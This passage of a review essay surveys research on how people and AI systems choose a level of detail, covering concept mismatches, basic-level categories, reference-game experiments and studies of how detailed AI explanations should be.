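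The researchers then asked 100 people to watch the same walks and judge, for each walker, which goal the walker preferred and whether the walker knew about the notches. In the hardest case 70% got the preference right, and in the other three cases 98% or 99% did. People's judgments of preference correlated at 0.97 with the joint method and 0.76 with the standard one, though each correlation rests on only four cases. The instructions told participants that notches were hard to see and that some walkers might not be paying attention to them. The experiment therefore shows that people can take another person's simplified picture into account when someone has pointed out the possibility, but not that they would think of it themselves.

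Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly in *Concept Alignment* that people and AI systems must align their concepts before they can attempt to align values. The maze results support a weaker claim, because the successful method infers concepts and values together, so neither comes first. An observer who ignores construals would also be right about a walker who prefers yellow and ignores the notches, since that walker goes to yellow anyway. Differences in concepts distort the inference only when the missing detail affects how the person can act on their preferences.

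It is also debatable whether all of this is about concepts. Alice knows what an unlocked building is, and only lacks a fact about this one. Rane and colleagues give similar examples, such as a driver who merges into a lane without seeing the car in the blind spot. Their mathematics treats a missing fact and a missing distinction alike, because both make T̃ differ from T, but the remedies differ. Someone can tell Alice in one sentence that the door is open, but a person who has never distinguished two kinds of mushroom has to learn how to tell them apart.

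The researchers knew in advance that notches were the detail a walker might overlook, and they built that possibility into the model. They acknowledge that real situations have countless such details and that a hard-coded model would not be enough.

### Choosing a level for a user whose knowledge is uncertain

A system that explains its plans can use the user's questions as evidence of how the user understands the task. *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) presents a method that uses this evidence to choose how much detail to give.

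Suppose a Mars rover plans to return to its base and recharge before driving to a rock to take a sample. The operator asks why it doesn't go straight to the rock. This proposed alternative, or "foil", would work if batteries never ran down, so the operator's picture of the task probably leaves out the battery.

The rover's detailed model of the task consists of facts such as "the battery is above 75%" and "the storage container is full". Dropping a fact produces a more abstract model, which treats situations that differ only in that fact as the same. Each abstract model therefore partitions the possible situations, and the full model refines all these partitions. The researchers arrange the models in a lattice, a network in which each link adds or removes one fact. With five facts that a user might not know, a complete lattice has 32 models.

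The rover doesn't know which of these models matches the operator's understanding, but it can rule out any model in which the foil fails, because the operator wouldn't have proposed a plan that failed in their own model. Of the remaining models, the rover needs to consider only the most abstract. Adding a fact to a model can add requirements to a plan but never removes any, so an explanation that defeats the foil for the least informed user also defeats it for anyone who knows more.

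The rover then looks for the smallest set of facts that makes the foil fail. Here it only needs to explain that sampling rock requires a battery above 75%. It doesn't need to mention its storage container or the battery levels that other actions require.

A more expert user would propose a different plan. In *Using state abstractions to compute personalized contrastive explanations for AI agent behavior* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2021), an engineer suggests driving straight to the rock and charging from the solar cells there. The battery requirement doesn't rule out this plan, so the rover explains that its solar panels aren't activated. The engineer gets a more specialized answer by asking about this plan, without having to state a level of expertise.

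When users propose several alternatives at once, finding the smallest explanation is NP-complete, which means that no one knows a method that is fast on every large problem. One shortcut is to keep choosing the fact that rules out the most alternatives per change to the user's model. On a standard set of rover problems with four alternatives each, explaining everything that users might not know would have taken about 193 changes on average. The smallest explanations took 10.9 changes and the shortcut's took 11.4, but the shortcut needed only about a quarter of the computing time required to find the smallest ones.

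The 2021 paper also reports a small experiment in which 28 students played a puzzle game whose rules they had to work out, and received an explanation whenever they tried an impossible move. Those who saw abstract explanations finished in 164 seconds on average, compared with 201 for those who saw the complete model. They reported less mental demand but rated their own performance as worse. The experiment didn't test the search for the best level, because the program picked one of the unmet requirements at random and built the explanation around it. The results are modest evidence that leaving out irrelevant detail helps.

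In *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, Krarup, Coles and colleagues asked 20 people to explain why one plan was worse than another or why a task had become impossible. Of the 160 explanations, 94% cited some detail that a planner could remove from the problem, such as a weight limit on a bridge. This is a loose test of whether people explain plans by picking out a few relevant details, since almost any sensible reason would count. The results give less support to the principle of minimal detail. Of the 151 explanations that cited such details, 80 cited more than one, and 48 of the 265 details had no bearing on the difference. People may include extra details because they find them helpful, or because they haven't worked out which ones matter. Krarup and colleagues add that researchers have not directly compared the abstraction-based methods.

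Users can also struggle with an explanation because the reasoning is too hard for them, even if they know all the facts. *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati) addresses this by starting with the full model and simplifying it for as long as the answer remains true. For example, a robot chef that can't bake a cake might find that the task would still be impossible if its hands never slipped and it could reach everything in the kitchen. It can then leave motion planning out of its explanation and say that it can't mix the batter without a whisk.

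Expertise-level modeling was designed for users whose partition is coarser than the system's. The 2021 paper extends it to users with false beliefs by giving them the correct information about every fact in the explanation, even those they may already know. But the method still can't represent a user whose model contains facts that the system's model lacks. For example, a robot whose model contains only species and genera has no model in its lattice for a cook who thinks in terms of what is edible. The method also depends on the user objecting to the plan, because a user who accepts it without question provides no evidence about what they understand.

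### Repairing a mismatch in conversation

People often sort out such differences by talking. *Alignment Games*, which introduced the poster for a five-year-old, proposes a way to design AI systems that can do the same. Subramonyam and colleagues describe each party's understanding of a request as a "situated conceptual frame", which has eight parts:

- The attributes that matter, such as typography and the amount of text.
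- The possible values of each attribute.
- The preferred values, such as rounded letters.
- Relations between attributes, such as larger letters needing more space between lines.
- Constraints, such as a minimum contrast between text and background.
- What to optimize, such as readability.
- How important each part is.
- The broader framing, such as a children's museum display or a birthday invitation.

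Conceptual misalignment is a task-relevant difference between two frames. A partition shows which things someone treats alike, and a frame can help explain why. The robot that brings a deadly mushroom has "genus" but not "edibility" among its attributes. Attributes can also have attributes of their own. Typography, for example, includes the font, weight and size of the letters. Two people may therefore agree on an attribute but break it down in different levels of detail.

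Subramonyam and colleagues list 34 "moves" for finding and repairing differences. Some change the information available, for instance by giving an example or a counterexample. Others, such as "decompose" and "abstract", change how the listener reasons. "Decompose" splits a coarse attribute into finer ones, and "abstract" moves the discussion up or down a level. The rest edit the frame directly by adding an attribute, setting a constraint or changing a priority.

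Examples and counterexamples work well in the mushroom case. Suppose the robot considers four possible meanings for "like this": the same species, the same genus, edible, or any mushroom. If the person adds an edible mushroom from another genus as a second example, only "edible" and "any mushroom" remain. If the person then points to the deadly species in the first genus and says "not like this", only "edible" remains. A robot with no concept of edibility would have no possible meanings left. It still couldn't tell what to bring, but it could detect that its concepts don't fit the request and ask for help.

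Subramonyam and colleagues aim for "task-sufficient" alignment, in which the two sides' frames can differ as long as the differences don't affect the work. If the person only wants enough mushrooms for one dinner and the species they pointed to is plentiful, the robot that goes by species will do. The best move also depends on how precisely someone has located the problem and how much effort a repair would take. Someone who only senses that a poster "feels off" may need to compare alternatives before changing anything. A broad correction may spoil parts that were already right.

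Subramonyam and colleagues apply the framework to problems that users had reported with three existing systems. In one, teachers used AI to write quiz questions from a textbook, and the AI had trouble identifying what to focus on. They suggest that the system could show which attributes it uses to determine importance, such as how often a name appears. The teacher could then remove that attribute and give more weight to causes and effects.

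No one has tested this framework with users. The researchers acknowledge that the differences they infer may not have caused the reported problems, and that they haven't shown their repairs to be the best ones. Their catalog is useful for thinking about what an interface could offer, but it provides no evidence that people would find the right move more easily than a better prompt.

Another difficulty with showing users an AI system's frame is that it may not reflect what happens inside the model, as Subramonyam and colleagues warn. They treat the frame as a working description of the system's interpretation. A robot could display "edible" and still choose mushrooms by genus, so users would need to check the mushrooms as well as the description.

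### Why the same word can hide a mismatch

A listener can hear a word correctly and still misunderstand it. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, points out that Shannon's theory of communication assumes fixed rules for encoding and decoding messages that both sides know, so a listener who receives every symbol correctly has received the whole message. But people's rules are private and can drift apart without anyone noticing.

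Two partitions can also agree on most of the cases that come up. Suppose the person in the wood points to one of the six edible species at random, and the robot brings everything in the same genus. Four of the six belong to genera with no deadly species, so two times out of three the robot brings only edible mushrooms. The person then concludes that the robot understood, and after several good baskets may be less likely to check the one that contains a deadly species.

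A finer partition can go unnoticed even longer. The robot that goes by species never brings anything the person didn't want, and the person can't see the five kinds it left in the wood, so they might conclude that it was a poor year for mushrooms.

Asking for confirmation doesn't help if the question repeats the words of the request. The person will answer "yes" to "You want more like this?" whichever meaning the robot is using. It is better to ask about a case where the possible meanings give different answers, such as "Should I bring this one too?" about the other species in the genus. To choose that case, the robot must already allow for "like this" having more than one meaning.

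People catch many misunderstandings during ordinary conversation. Abbaschian cites research showing that someone starts a repair, for instance by asking what the other person meant, about once every 1.4 minutes. But another study Abbaschian cites found that people are less likely to start a repair when they know they are talking to an artificial agent, so AI systems may have to do more of the checking themselves. Subramonyam and colleagues imagine a system that is asked to make something look "professional". It explains that it was aiming for visual restraint but that the user's examples suggest authority and clarity, and asks which matters more.

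## Experiments on how specifically people name things and answer questions

People in the same community tend to settle on the same level of detail without discussing it, which prevents many misunderstandings. Psychologists have studied this default level since the 1950s, mostly by showing people pictures and recording the names they use. In more recent experiments, a listener has to act on the name, and speakers then often use a different level.

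### The level of usual utility

*How Shall a Thing Be Called?* (Brown, 1958) asks why adults make such uniform choices when they name things for children. The same coin is a dime, money, a metal object and a 1952 dime, but adults call it "dime" or "money" and almost never "metal object".

A preference for the shortest or most common word would explain why people say "dog" rather than "quadruped", but not why they call a pineapple a "pineapple" when "fruit" is both shorter and more common. People may say "pineapple" more often than "fruit" when they are talking about pineapples in particular. Brown pointed out that nobody had counted, and that a count would still not explain why one name had become more common than the other.

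Brown answered that the usual name groups things the way people need to group them for most purposes. He called this the "level of usual utility". For example, people call a coin a dime because it buys as much as any other dime but not the same amount as a nickel. A family calls its dog Prince because another dog couldn't replace him, while the neighbors call him a dog. When the language has no word for a distinction that matters, people make up a name. Parents who let a child sit on the old chairs but not on the new one might start calling the new one "the good chair".

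Brown supported this with examples but didn't run an experiment. The idea also risks becoming circular if our only evidence that a level is useful is that people name things at that level. Testing it requires a measure of usefulness that doesn't depend on names.

### Rosch's experiments on the basic level

In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) provided several such measures. They started from the observation that certain attributes tend to occur together. For example, a creature with feathers is more likely to have wings than one with fur. They predicted that the basic level would be the broadest level at which members of a category still share many attributes.

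In their first experiment, 200 students listed attributes for the names of objects at three levels, such as furniture, chair and kitchen chair. Twenty students saw each name, and an attribute counted only if at least six of them listed it. These are the average counts for four of the nine taxonomies:

| Taxonomy | Broad name | Middle names | Specific names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture, chair, kitchen chair | 3 | 9.0 | 10.3 |
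| Vehicle, car, sports car | 4 | 8.7 | 11.2 |
| Fruit, apple, Delicious apple | 7 | 12.3 | 13.7 |
| Bird, sparrow, song sparrow | 11 | 14.7 | 15.3 |

Moving from "furniture" to names like "chair" adds six attributes, and moving on to names like "kitchen chair" adds little more than one. The students already listed 11 attributes for "bird", which was a surprise because anthropologists' work on plant and animal names had suggested that the basic level would be "sparrow" or "oak". Trees and fish showed the same pattern. Rosch and colleagues suspected that their city-dwelling students didn't know what distinguishes one kind of bird or tree from another.

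Other measures also favored the basic level. People described many movements they would use with any chair, but almost none they would use with furniture in general. When the researchers blended the outlines of two objects of the same basic kind, such as two chairs, people could still name the kind 78% of the time. After hearing a name, people took 535 milliseconds to confirm that a picture matched it if the name was basic-level, 591 if it was broader and 659 if it was more specific.

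The researchers then asked students to name pictures arranged in three kinds of packet. Broad names were enough to tell the pictures apart in the first kind, basic-level names were necessary in the second, and specific names were necessary in the third. The kind of packet made almost no difference, with students giving between 530 and 533 basic-level names out of about 540 in each case. Students knew the broad and specific names too, since a separate group made no errors with the broad names and few with the specific names of manufactured objects.

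However, the students wrote each name under its picture, and no one had to find the picture from the name. The experiment shows that people have a strong default when they only want to say what something is, but it didn't test whether they would keep to it when a listener couldn't tell from the name which thing they meant.

### Category utility

Rosch and colleagues explained the basic level through cue validity, the probability that something with a given attribute belongs to a category. For each category, they added up the cue validities of its attributes. One difficulty is that every chair is also furniture, so anything with four legs and a seat is at least as likely to be furniture as to be a chair. They acknowledged in a footnote that the broadest category would always score highest if their total were a true probability.

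Gluck and Corter (1985), in *Information, Uncertainty, and the Utility of Categories*, introduced a measure that avoids this problem. Corter and Gluck (1992), in *Explaining Basic Categories*, proposed that the categories a culture comes to prefer are those that best help people predict the features of things. The measure is called category utility:

CU(c) = P(c) × [sum of P(f | c)² − sum of P(f)²]

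Here c is a category, such as "dog", and f is a feature, such as "has fur". The probabilities are squared because the formula assumes a person who guesses each feature as often as it occurs. If 70% of dogs have brown eyes, this person guesses "brown" 70% of the time and is right in 70% of those cases, so they correctly guess "brown" for 49% of dogs. The bracket is therefore the number of extra features the person gets right by knowing the category. Multiplying by P(c), the share of things that belong to the category, lowers the score of categories that rarely apply.

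Suppose a pet shop has two dalmatians, two greyhounds, two canaries and two parrots. The dogs differ from the birds in three attributes: body covering, number of legs and the sound they make. Each of the four kinds has its own coloring. Without knowing an animal's category, the guesser gets 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 1.75 of the four attributes right on average. If the guesser knows the animal is a dog, the average rises to 3.5, because the first three attributes are certain and there are only two possible colorings.

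| Category | Share of the animals | Attributes guessed right | Improvement | Category utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 1 | 1.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 1/2 | 3.5 | 1.75 | 0.88 |
| Dalmatian | 1/4 | 4 | 2.25 | 0.56 |

"Dog" scores highest because the guesser learns nearly as much from it as from "dalmatian", and it applies twice as often. This result depends on scoring one category at a time. If we add up the scores of all the categories at each level, the four specific kinds get 2.25 and "dog" and "bird" together get only 1.75, because splitting categories never makes features harder to predict on average. Dividing these totals by the number of categories restores the preference for "dog" and "bird". Category utility therefore penalizes having many categories, much as the information bottleneck penalizes complexity. The category utility formula fixes the size of the penalty, whereas users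 of the bottleneck have to choose β.

The result also depends on which features we count. Hollink, Bilgin and van Ossenbruggen (2020), in *Is it a Fruit, an Apple or a Granny Smith?*, note that the concept hierarchies used in software seldom record features such as "can fly", so designers often can't calculate category utility from them. They instead trained a classifier to find basic-level concepts from clues such as the length of the word, how often it appears in books and the length of its dictionary definition. The classifier was accurate within a single domain but less accurate in domains it wasn't trained on.

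### How expertise changes the default

Category utility predicts that learning more about a domain can change which level is best. If a visitor to the pet shop knows five more attributes that differ among all four kinds, such as temperament and usual diet, "dog" and "dalmatian" have the same category utility, 1.5. With a sixth such attribute, "dalmatian" has the higher category utility.

Rosch and colleagues came across an expert, a former airplane mechanic. Most of their students treated "airplane" as a basic-level category, but the mechanic listed many more attributes, described different movements for different types of engine, and pictured airplanes from underneath. But even the mechanic found single-engine and twin-engine Cessnas quite similar.

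Tanaka and Taylor (1991), in *Object Categories and Expertise*, studied the effect systematically with 12 dog experts and 12 bird experts, each with at least ten years of experience. Each group served as novices in the other's field. When experts listed features in their own field, they added almost as many new features for specific kinds, such as "robin", as for "bird". In the other field, they added far fewer for specific kinds, as Rosch's students had.

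The experts then named pictures as quickly as they could. In their own field they used specific names 57% of the time, compared with 21% outside it. Bird experts used specific names for 74% of the birds, but dog experts used them for only 40% of the dogs. Tanaka and Taylor suggest the groups differ because birdwatching consists largely of telling species apart, while people who breed or train dogs tend to concentrate on one or two breeds. This fits Brown's view that names depend on what people do with things, and it suggests that knowledge alone doesn't determine which name people use by default.

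Recognition times changed as well:

| Experts and pictures | Specific name | Basic-level name |
|---|---|---|
| Bird experts, birds | 635 ms | 616 ms |
| Bird experts, dogs | 731 ms | 638 ms |
| Dog experts, dogs | 608 ms | 630 ms |
| Dog experts, birds | 824 ms | 737 ms |

Expertise removed the disadvantage of specific names but didn't clearly reverse it. Tanaka and Taylor conclude that the basic level had not moved, but that the specific level had become just as easy to use. They argue that "dog" remains the broadest level at which the animals have similar shapes, whoever is looking at them. Whether this counts as a shift depends partly on the definition, but the naming results matter more for predicting what a person will say.

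A whole community can also use more specific names by default. Tanaka and Taylor cite research on the Tzeltal Maya, a farming people who usually name common plants at the level of "oak", where most of Rosch's students would have said "tree". So a system can't assume one list of basic-level words will suit everyone. But Tanaka and Taylor's experts, like Rosch's students, were naming pictures without having to help anyone, so the results don't show how they would talk to a beginner.

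### The Rational Speech Acts model

Suppose a speaker and a listener both see pictures of a dalmatian, a greyhound and a squirrel, and the speaker wants the listener to pick the dalmatian. A listener who takes words literally will choose at random among the pictures that fit the word. This listener picks the dalmatian with probability 1 after hearing "dalmatian", 1/2 after "dog" and 1/3 after "animal".

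The Rational Speech Acts model predicts what a speaker will say by weighing these chances against the cost of each word:

P(word | thing) is proportional to exp(λ × ln P(thing | word) − cost(word))

P(thing | word) is the literal listener's chance of picking the right thing. λ (lambda) is the weight the speaker gives this chance relative to the word's cost, which might reflect its length or rarity. The speaker uses better words more often, but doesn't always use the best one.

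For illustration, let λ be 4 and let each letter cost 1/6, so that "dog" costs 0.5, "animal" 1 and "dalmatian" 1.5. The model then predicts:

| The other two pictures | "Dalmatian" | "Dog" | "Animal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyhound and squirrel | 84% | 14% | 2% |
| Elephant and squirrel | 27% | 73% | under 1% |
| Chair and car | 19% | 51% | 31% |

Without the greyhound, "dog" identifies the dalmatian as reliably as "dalmatian" does, so the model favors the shorter word. When the dalmatian is next to a chair and a car, all three words identify it, and the model still favors "dog" because it is the shortest. The model can thus produce a preference for the basic level without any rule that favors it.

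Graf, Degen and colleagues, in *Animal, dog, or dalmatian?*, tested the model in 2016 with 28 pairs of people. In each trial both people saw the same three pictures in different positions, and the speaker typed messages in a chat box to get the listener to choose the right one. Each pair completed 36 target trials, mixed with 36 others in which the objects differed only in size and color. The targets came from nine basic-level categories, with four specific kinds in each, and the other two pictures came from one of four contexts:

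- One object of the same basic kind and one from the same broad category, such as a greyhound and a squirrel.
- Two objects from the same broad category.
- One object from the same broad category and one unrelated object.
- Two unrelated objects.

Speakers mostly used the specific name in the first context and the basic-level name in the others. Rosch, by contrast, found that the surrounding pictures hardly mattered. The most obvious reason for the difference is that these speakers had a listener.

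Speakers also used specific names more often when a broad name would have been ambiguous than when any name would do. If people simply used the basic level whenever they could, specific names would be equally common in both cases. Speakers used longer specific names less often, so they were more willing to say "pug" than "chihuahua". Word frequency had no effect on its own, though among the shorter specific names, speakers used the more frequent words more often.

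Speakers also tended to choose a more specific name when the object was not typical of its basic-level name. A separate group of 240 people rated how typical each pictured object was of its possible names, and the panda scored 0.75 as a "bear" and 0.98 as a "panda bear". A basic-level word can therefore seem wrong for an atypical object even when it is true, short and sufficient.

To include typicality, Graf and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no meanings in our example with graded ones. With their graded meanings, the literal listener picks the right picture only 58% of the time, even when a name fits that picture perfectly and the other two not at all. This helps explain why the best-fitting λ was as high as 10.8. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with people's choices averaged by context, and 0.79 for individual targets. The researchers fitted three weights to the same data,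 so the model might predict new choices less well.

The model predicted broad names more often than people used them. As in Brown's example, people call a pineapple a "pineapple" even next to a chair, where the shorter, more common word "fruit" would be enough to identify it. Graf and colleagues also leave open why basic-level words are short and common. If these words became short because people used them often, their length can't be why people first preferred them.

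In a fifth of the successful trials, the speaker used only a description, such as "barks" or "the thing facing left", instead of naming a category from the taxonomy. The researchers left these trials out of the analysis. A description like this can apply to things in every category and still be the easiest way to identify one of three pictures.

### Informativeness against the basic level

The basic-level name was often sufficient in Graf's game, so it is hard to tell how willing speakers would be to use a different one. Kobrock, Uhlemann and Gotzner (2024), in *Superordinate referring expressions in abstraction*, designed a game in which only one level of specificity was right each time. Speakers saw six pictures, two of them marked as targets, and completed the sentence "Select all images with ..." for a listener. The right word was "dalmatian" for two dalmatians shown with another dog,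 "dog" for a pug and a dalmatian shown with another animal, and "animal" for a pug and a parrot shown with unrelated objects.

The study used data from 58 pairs who played up to 18 rounds each. Speakers nearly always chose the level that the pictures required. A statistical model estimated the probability of this at 97% when the required level was basic, 99% when it was broad and 90% when it was specific. When the specific level was required, most of the exceptions were basic-level words, used alone or with a description, as in "spotted dog". Listeners found both targets 98% of the time when the speaker used the right level and 84% of the time otherwise.

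Speakers still produced basic-level names in roughly 20% less time than other names, which suggests that they were willing to do extra work to be understood when they used the slower names. Listeners were about equally fast at all levels. Kobrock and colleagues conclude that the basic level's advantage may come from how easily people retrieve words rather than how they categorize things.

This conclusion is plausible but unsettled. When the researchers accounted for word length, the speakers' advantage fell by about half and became much less certain, which supports their conclusion. But Tanaka and Taylor cite experiments with made-up categories, which found that short and common names don't explain why people recognize pictures fastest at the basic level. Kobrock and colleagues also recorded the listener's time only after two clicks, which they acknowledge could hide small differences.

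The game shows that broad words are useful for naming different kinds of things together. A speaker can always call a single dog "dog", but needs "animal" to cover a pug and a parrot together. Choe and Papafragou (2025), in *Distributional signatures of superordinate nouns*, found a similar pattern in how adults talk to children. Broad nouns appear in plurals and after words such as "kind of" more often than basic-level nouns do. Adults sometimes use a broad noun for one object, typically because they don't know its usual name, and they tend to make this clear. Choe and Papafragou quote a parent from an earlier study who called something "some sort of animal".

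### Answers from people who are not sure

That parent, like anyone who answers from memory or makes an estimate, had to decide how precise to be, since a more precise answer is more likely to be wrong. Speakers in naming games don't have this problem because they know exactly what the target is, so they can use a more specific name without being more likely to be wrong.

Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, studied how people evaluate estimates given as ranges. In one example, two people estimate how much the US federal government spent on education in 1987. One says $18 billion to $20 billion and the other says $20 billion to $40 billion. The correct answer is $22.5 billion, which only the wider range contains, but most participants preferred the narrower one.

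Yaniv and Foster describe these preferences with a score in which lower is better:

score = |t − m| / g + α × ln(g)

Here t is the true value, m is the middle of the range and g is its width. The first part measures the estimate's error relative to its stated precision. The second part penalizes wide ranges, and α (alpha) sets the size of the penalty. The narrow estimate scores 3.5/2 + α × ln 2, or 1.75 + 0.69α. The wide one scores 7.5/20 + α × ln 20, or about 0.38 + 3.00α. The narrow estimate is better whenever α is above about 0.6.

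It can be reasonable to prefer a precise answer that is slightly wrong over a vaguer correct one, because $20 billion is close enough to $22.5 billion for many purposes. But this only holds when a nearly right answer is useful. A cook who is told that a death cap is a similar-looking edible mushroom could be poisoned, and people who also favor precision on questions like this will reward the wrong answers.

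In *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002) had people answer questions about quantities at both a fine and a coarse level, then choose which answer to report. People tended to choose the coarser answer when they had little confidence in the finer one. They didn't always choose the most precise answer or the one most likely to be right.

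The researchers explain this by proposing that people give the most precise answer they are confident enough in. Suppose someone trying to remember when a bridge opened is 30% sure it was 1937, 60% sure it was between 1935 and 1939, and 90% sure it was in the 1930s. They will say "the 1930s" if they want to be at least 80% sure, but will give the five-year range if 50% is enough.

The rule is easy to follow because speakers don't need to know exactly how much each extra detail is worth. But someone still has to set the threshold, which should depend on how much a mistake would harm the listener. The rule also assumes that people's confidence is roughly accurate. A speaker who is 90% sure of answers that are right half the time will choose answers that are too specific, even with a cautious threshold.

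### When people accept a compressed causal description

Speakers also choose a level of detail when they describe causes. *Building Compressed Causal Models of the World* (Kinney and Lombrozo, 2024) proposes that people prefer the simplest causal description that keeps the information they need for their decisions.

Suppose a plant comes in a red and a yellow variety, and both cause a rash in nine out of ten people who touch them. "This plant causes a rash" then describes both varieties without losing anything. If the red variety instead causes a rash in six out of ten people, the same sentence leaves out a real difference. That difference doesn't matter to a hiker who avoids anything likely to cause a rash, since they will avoid both varieties anyway, but it matters to a gardener who has to handle one of them.

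Kinney and Lombrozo tested the theory in six studies with more than 2,000 participants in total. As predicted, people preferred compressed descriptions when the missing detail didn't affect the decision, and were less willing to accept them when it did. This supports measuring distortion by its effect on the listener's decisions. It is weaker evidence about how people explain things spontaneously, because judging a prepared description is easier than working out which details a listener doesn't need.

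### Longer exchanges

Naming games show the speaker's choice clearly because they leave out most of what happens in a longer exchange. In Graf's game, each pair saw each target only once and kept the same roles. Both people could see every alternative, and a trial ended when the listener chose a picture. When someone asks a colleague to "file the invoices", neither of them sees the alternatives laid out, and they may not notice for weeks that they disagree about whether credit notes count as invoices. By then the colleague may also have adopted the other person's way of sorting things, or the two may have invented a name, like Brown's "good chair".

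*Negotiating the Granularity of Concepts during Communicative Interaction*, a conference poster by Greidanus Romaneli, Koch and colleagues, reports preliminary results on how pairs develop such habits. Eight pairs each played 94 rounds of a game in which one partner had to show the other where to put a shape on a digital board by moving a shape of their own. The partners couldn't speak, so they had to invent signals.

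When a new meaning came up, some pairs added a new signal for it and kept the old ones. The researchers call these pairs "splitters". Others, the "lumpers", switched to a new signal that covered both the new meaning and an existing one. Pairs facing the same task therefore settled on different levels of granularity. Eight pairs are too few to say how common each habit is, and people who already have a language may behave differently. But if the pattern holds, predicting how finely two partners will divide things up will require knowing what they have already said to each other, as well as the task and the available words.

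## Experiments on how detailed an AI explanation should be

In a naming game, the speaker succeeds when the listener picks the right picture, but success is harder to define for an explanation of an AI system. The user may want to predict what the system will do next, correct it when it goes wrong, or decide whether to rely on it, and an explanation that helps with one may not help with the others. Researchers also often ask people how well they think they understand a system, which is easier to measure than their actual understanding.

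Designers have plenty of advice on how detailed an explanation should be, but experiments give it only patchy support. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, argue that the granularity of an explanation should match the recipient's expertise. Others recommend a moderate amount of detail, or a short answer with more available on request.

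### Varying complexity and distortion separately

The information bottleneck trades complexity against informativeness. In *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2024) tested whether people find complex explanations tiring and informative ones useful, which doesn't follow from the tradeoff itself. They explained a system's reward functions by sorting the outcomes into groups and showing one value for each group.

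In their first experiment, the reward function gave every square of a five-by-five grid a value between −1 and 1. In the "Manhattan" grid, one square was worth 1, and values fell with the number of steps from it. In the "random" grid, the researchers drew each value at random, so the values of neighboring squares were unrelated. Each explanation was a heat map that showed all the squares in a group in the same color. The coarsest maps had a single group, so participants could not learn from them where the rewards were, and the finest had about eight.

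The researchers measured complexity as the mutual information between a square and its group, and distortion as the average squared error of the best possible prediction of each square's reward from its group.

More detailed maps normally have lower distortion, which makes it hard to tell whether detail or distortion affects people. The researchers therefore also made maps whose groups predicted something irrelevant, such as a square's column. Suppose a small grid has two squares worth 1 in the top row and two worth 0 in the bottom row. Grouping the squares by row takes one bit and leaves no distortion. Grouping them by column also takes one bit, but the best guess for every square is then 0.5, and the distortion is 0.25. The column map is therefore as detailed as the row map but doesn't help anyone tell which squares have higher rewards.

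Sanneman and colleagues multiply complexity by β, whereas the earlier formula multiplies informativeness by it. Raising β in their formula therefore makes the explanation coarser instead of finer. A β of 1/2 in their formula gives the same trade-off as a β of 2 in the earlier one.

Fifty-one people completed the grid survey, and the researchers analyzed the answers of 45. Each participant saw one map of each grid. With three ways of grouping the squares and five levels of complexity, there were 15 versions, so only about three people saw each one. Participants then did three things:

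- They ranked a set of the reward function's features by importance.
- They chose the best path from a start square to a goal square.
- They answered six standard questions about their workload, from a questionnaire called the NASA Task Load Index.

The ranking score compares the participant's order with the true order, pair by pair. If the true order of three squares is A, B, C and a participant answers A, C, B, both orders place A above B and A above C. They disagree about B and C, and "B above C" and "C above B" count as separate comparisons, so the score is 2 out of 4, or 0.5. The path score runs from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best. If the best path earns 4 points, the worst loses 4 and the participant's earns 2, the score is 0.75.

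The second experiment used colors. A color's reward depended on how much blue it contained, either directly ("continuous") or through eight bands whose rewards the researchers set by hand ("discontinuous"). Participants saw a heat map of the colors, then chose a path through a separate grid to collect colored samples. Forty-seven people completed this survey, and the researchers analyzed 45 of the responses.

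The table shows the rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1:

| Reward function | Ranking score and distortion | Path score and distortion | Workload and complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random grid | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Manhattan grid | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Colors, continuous | −0.47 | Weak, not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Colors, discontinuous | −0.40 | Weak, not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

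People ranked features less accurately as distortion rose, whichever reward function they saw. The correlation of −0.97 is partly expected, because the map limits the score. If it gives two squares the same color, even a perfectly attentive reader can't tell which is worth more. The scores were also low. A model the researchers fitted to both grids predicts a ranking score of only 0.35 for a map with no distortion, so participants were far from reproducing the full order.

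The path scores are better evidence of understanding, because participants had to use what they had learned. The corresponding model for paths predicts a nearly perfect score with no distortion and a score of about 0.58 at a distortion of 0.2, which is close to the highest distortion in the experiment.

The path score didn't work in the color experiment. Sanneman and colleagues point out that some participants found the best path by guessing, even with an uninformative map. Participants also had to apply what they learned from the color map to a different grid, whereas in the first experiment they crossed the heat map itself.

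The link between complexity and workload was weaker. When the researchers analyzed each reward function separately, it was clear only in the random grid. It became significant in both experiments when they combined the reward functions and accounted for some people reporting more workload than others. In that analysis, each extra bit added about 34 points to the workload score in the grids and 39 in the color experiment. But workload started much higher in the color task, where the fitted score was 156 for a map with no information, compared with 147 for a two-bit map in the grids. The experiments had different participants, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that an explanation that connects awkwardly to the task can burden people as much as extra detail does.

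Sanneman and colleagues propose that designers start with the highest workload a user can accept, find the complexity this allows, and then minimize distortion at that complexity. Their results support minimizing distortion more strongly than using complexity to predict workload. The method requires knowing the true reward function, and the experiment didn't test whether tailoring explanations to individual users in this way helps them.

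The researchers also suspect that, past some point, simplifying an explanation further might increase workload. They fitted straight lines to the data, so their analysis couldn't have shown this.

### The whole truth and nothing but the truth

*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013), a study of a music recommender, found signs that oversimplifying does make explanations harder to follow. In the paper's terms, an explanation can fall short in soundness (how much of what it says is true of the system) or in completeness (how much of the system it covers).

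Suppose a lender's model weighs ten factors. An explanation that names only the three that counted most is sound but incomplete. One that presents a simple rule that usually gives the same answer, as if the model followed that rule, is unsound. A third option is to use a coarser concept, such as "your existing commitments" instead of "your car loan", which can be just as sound.

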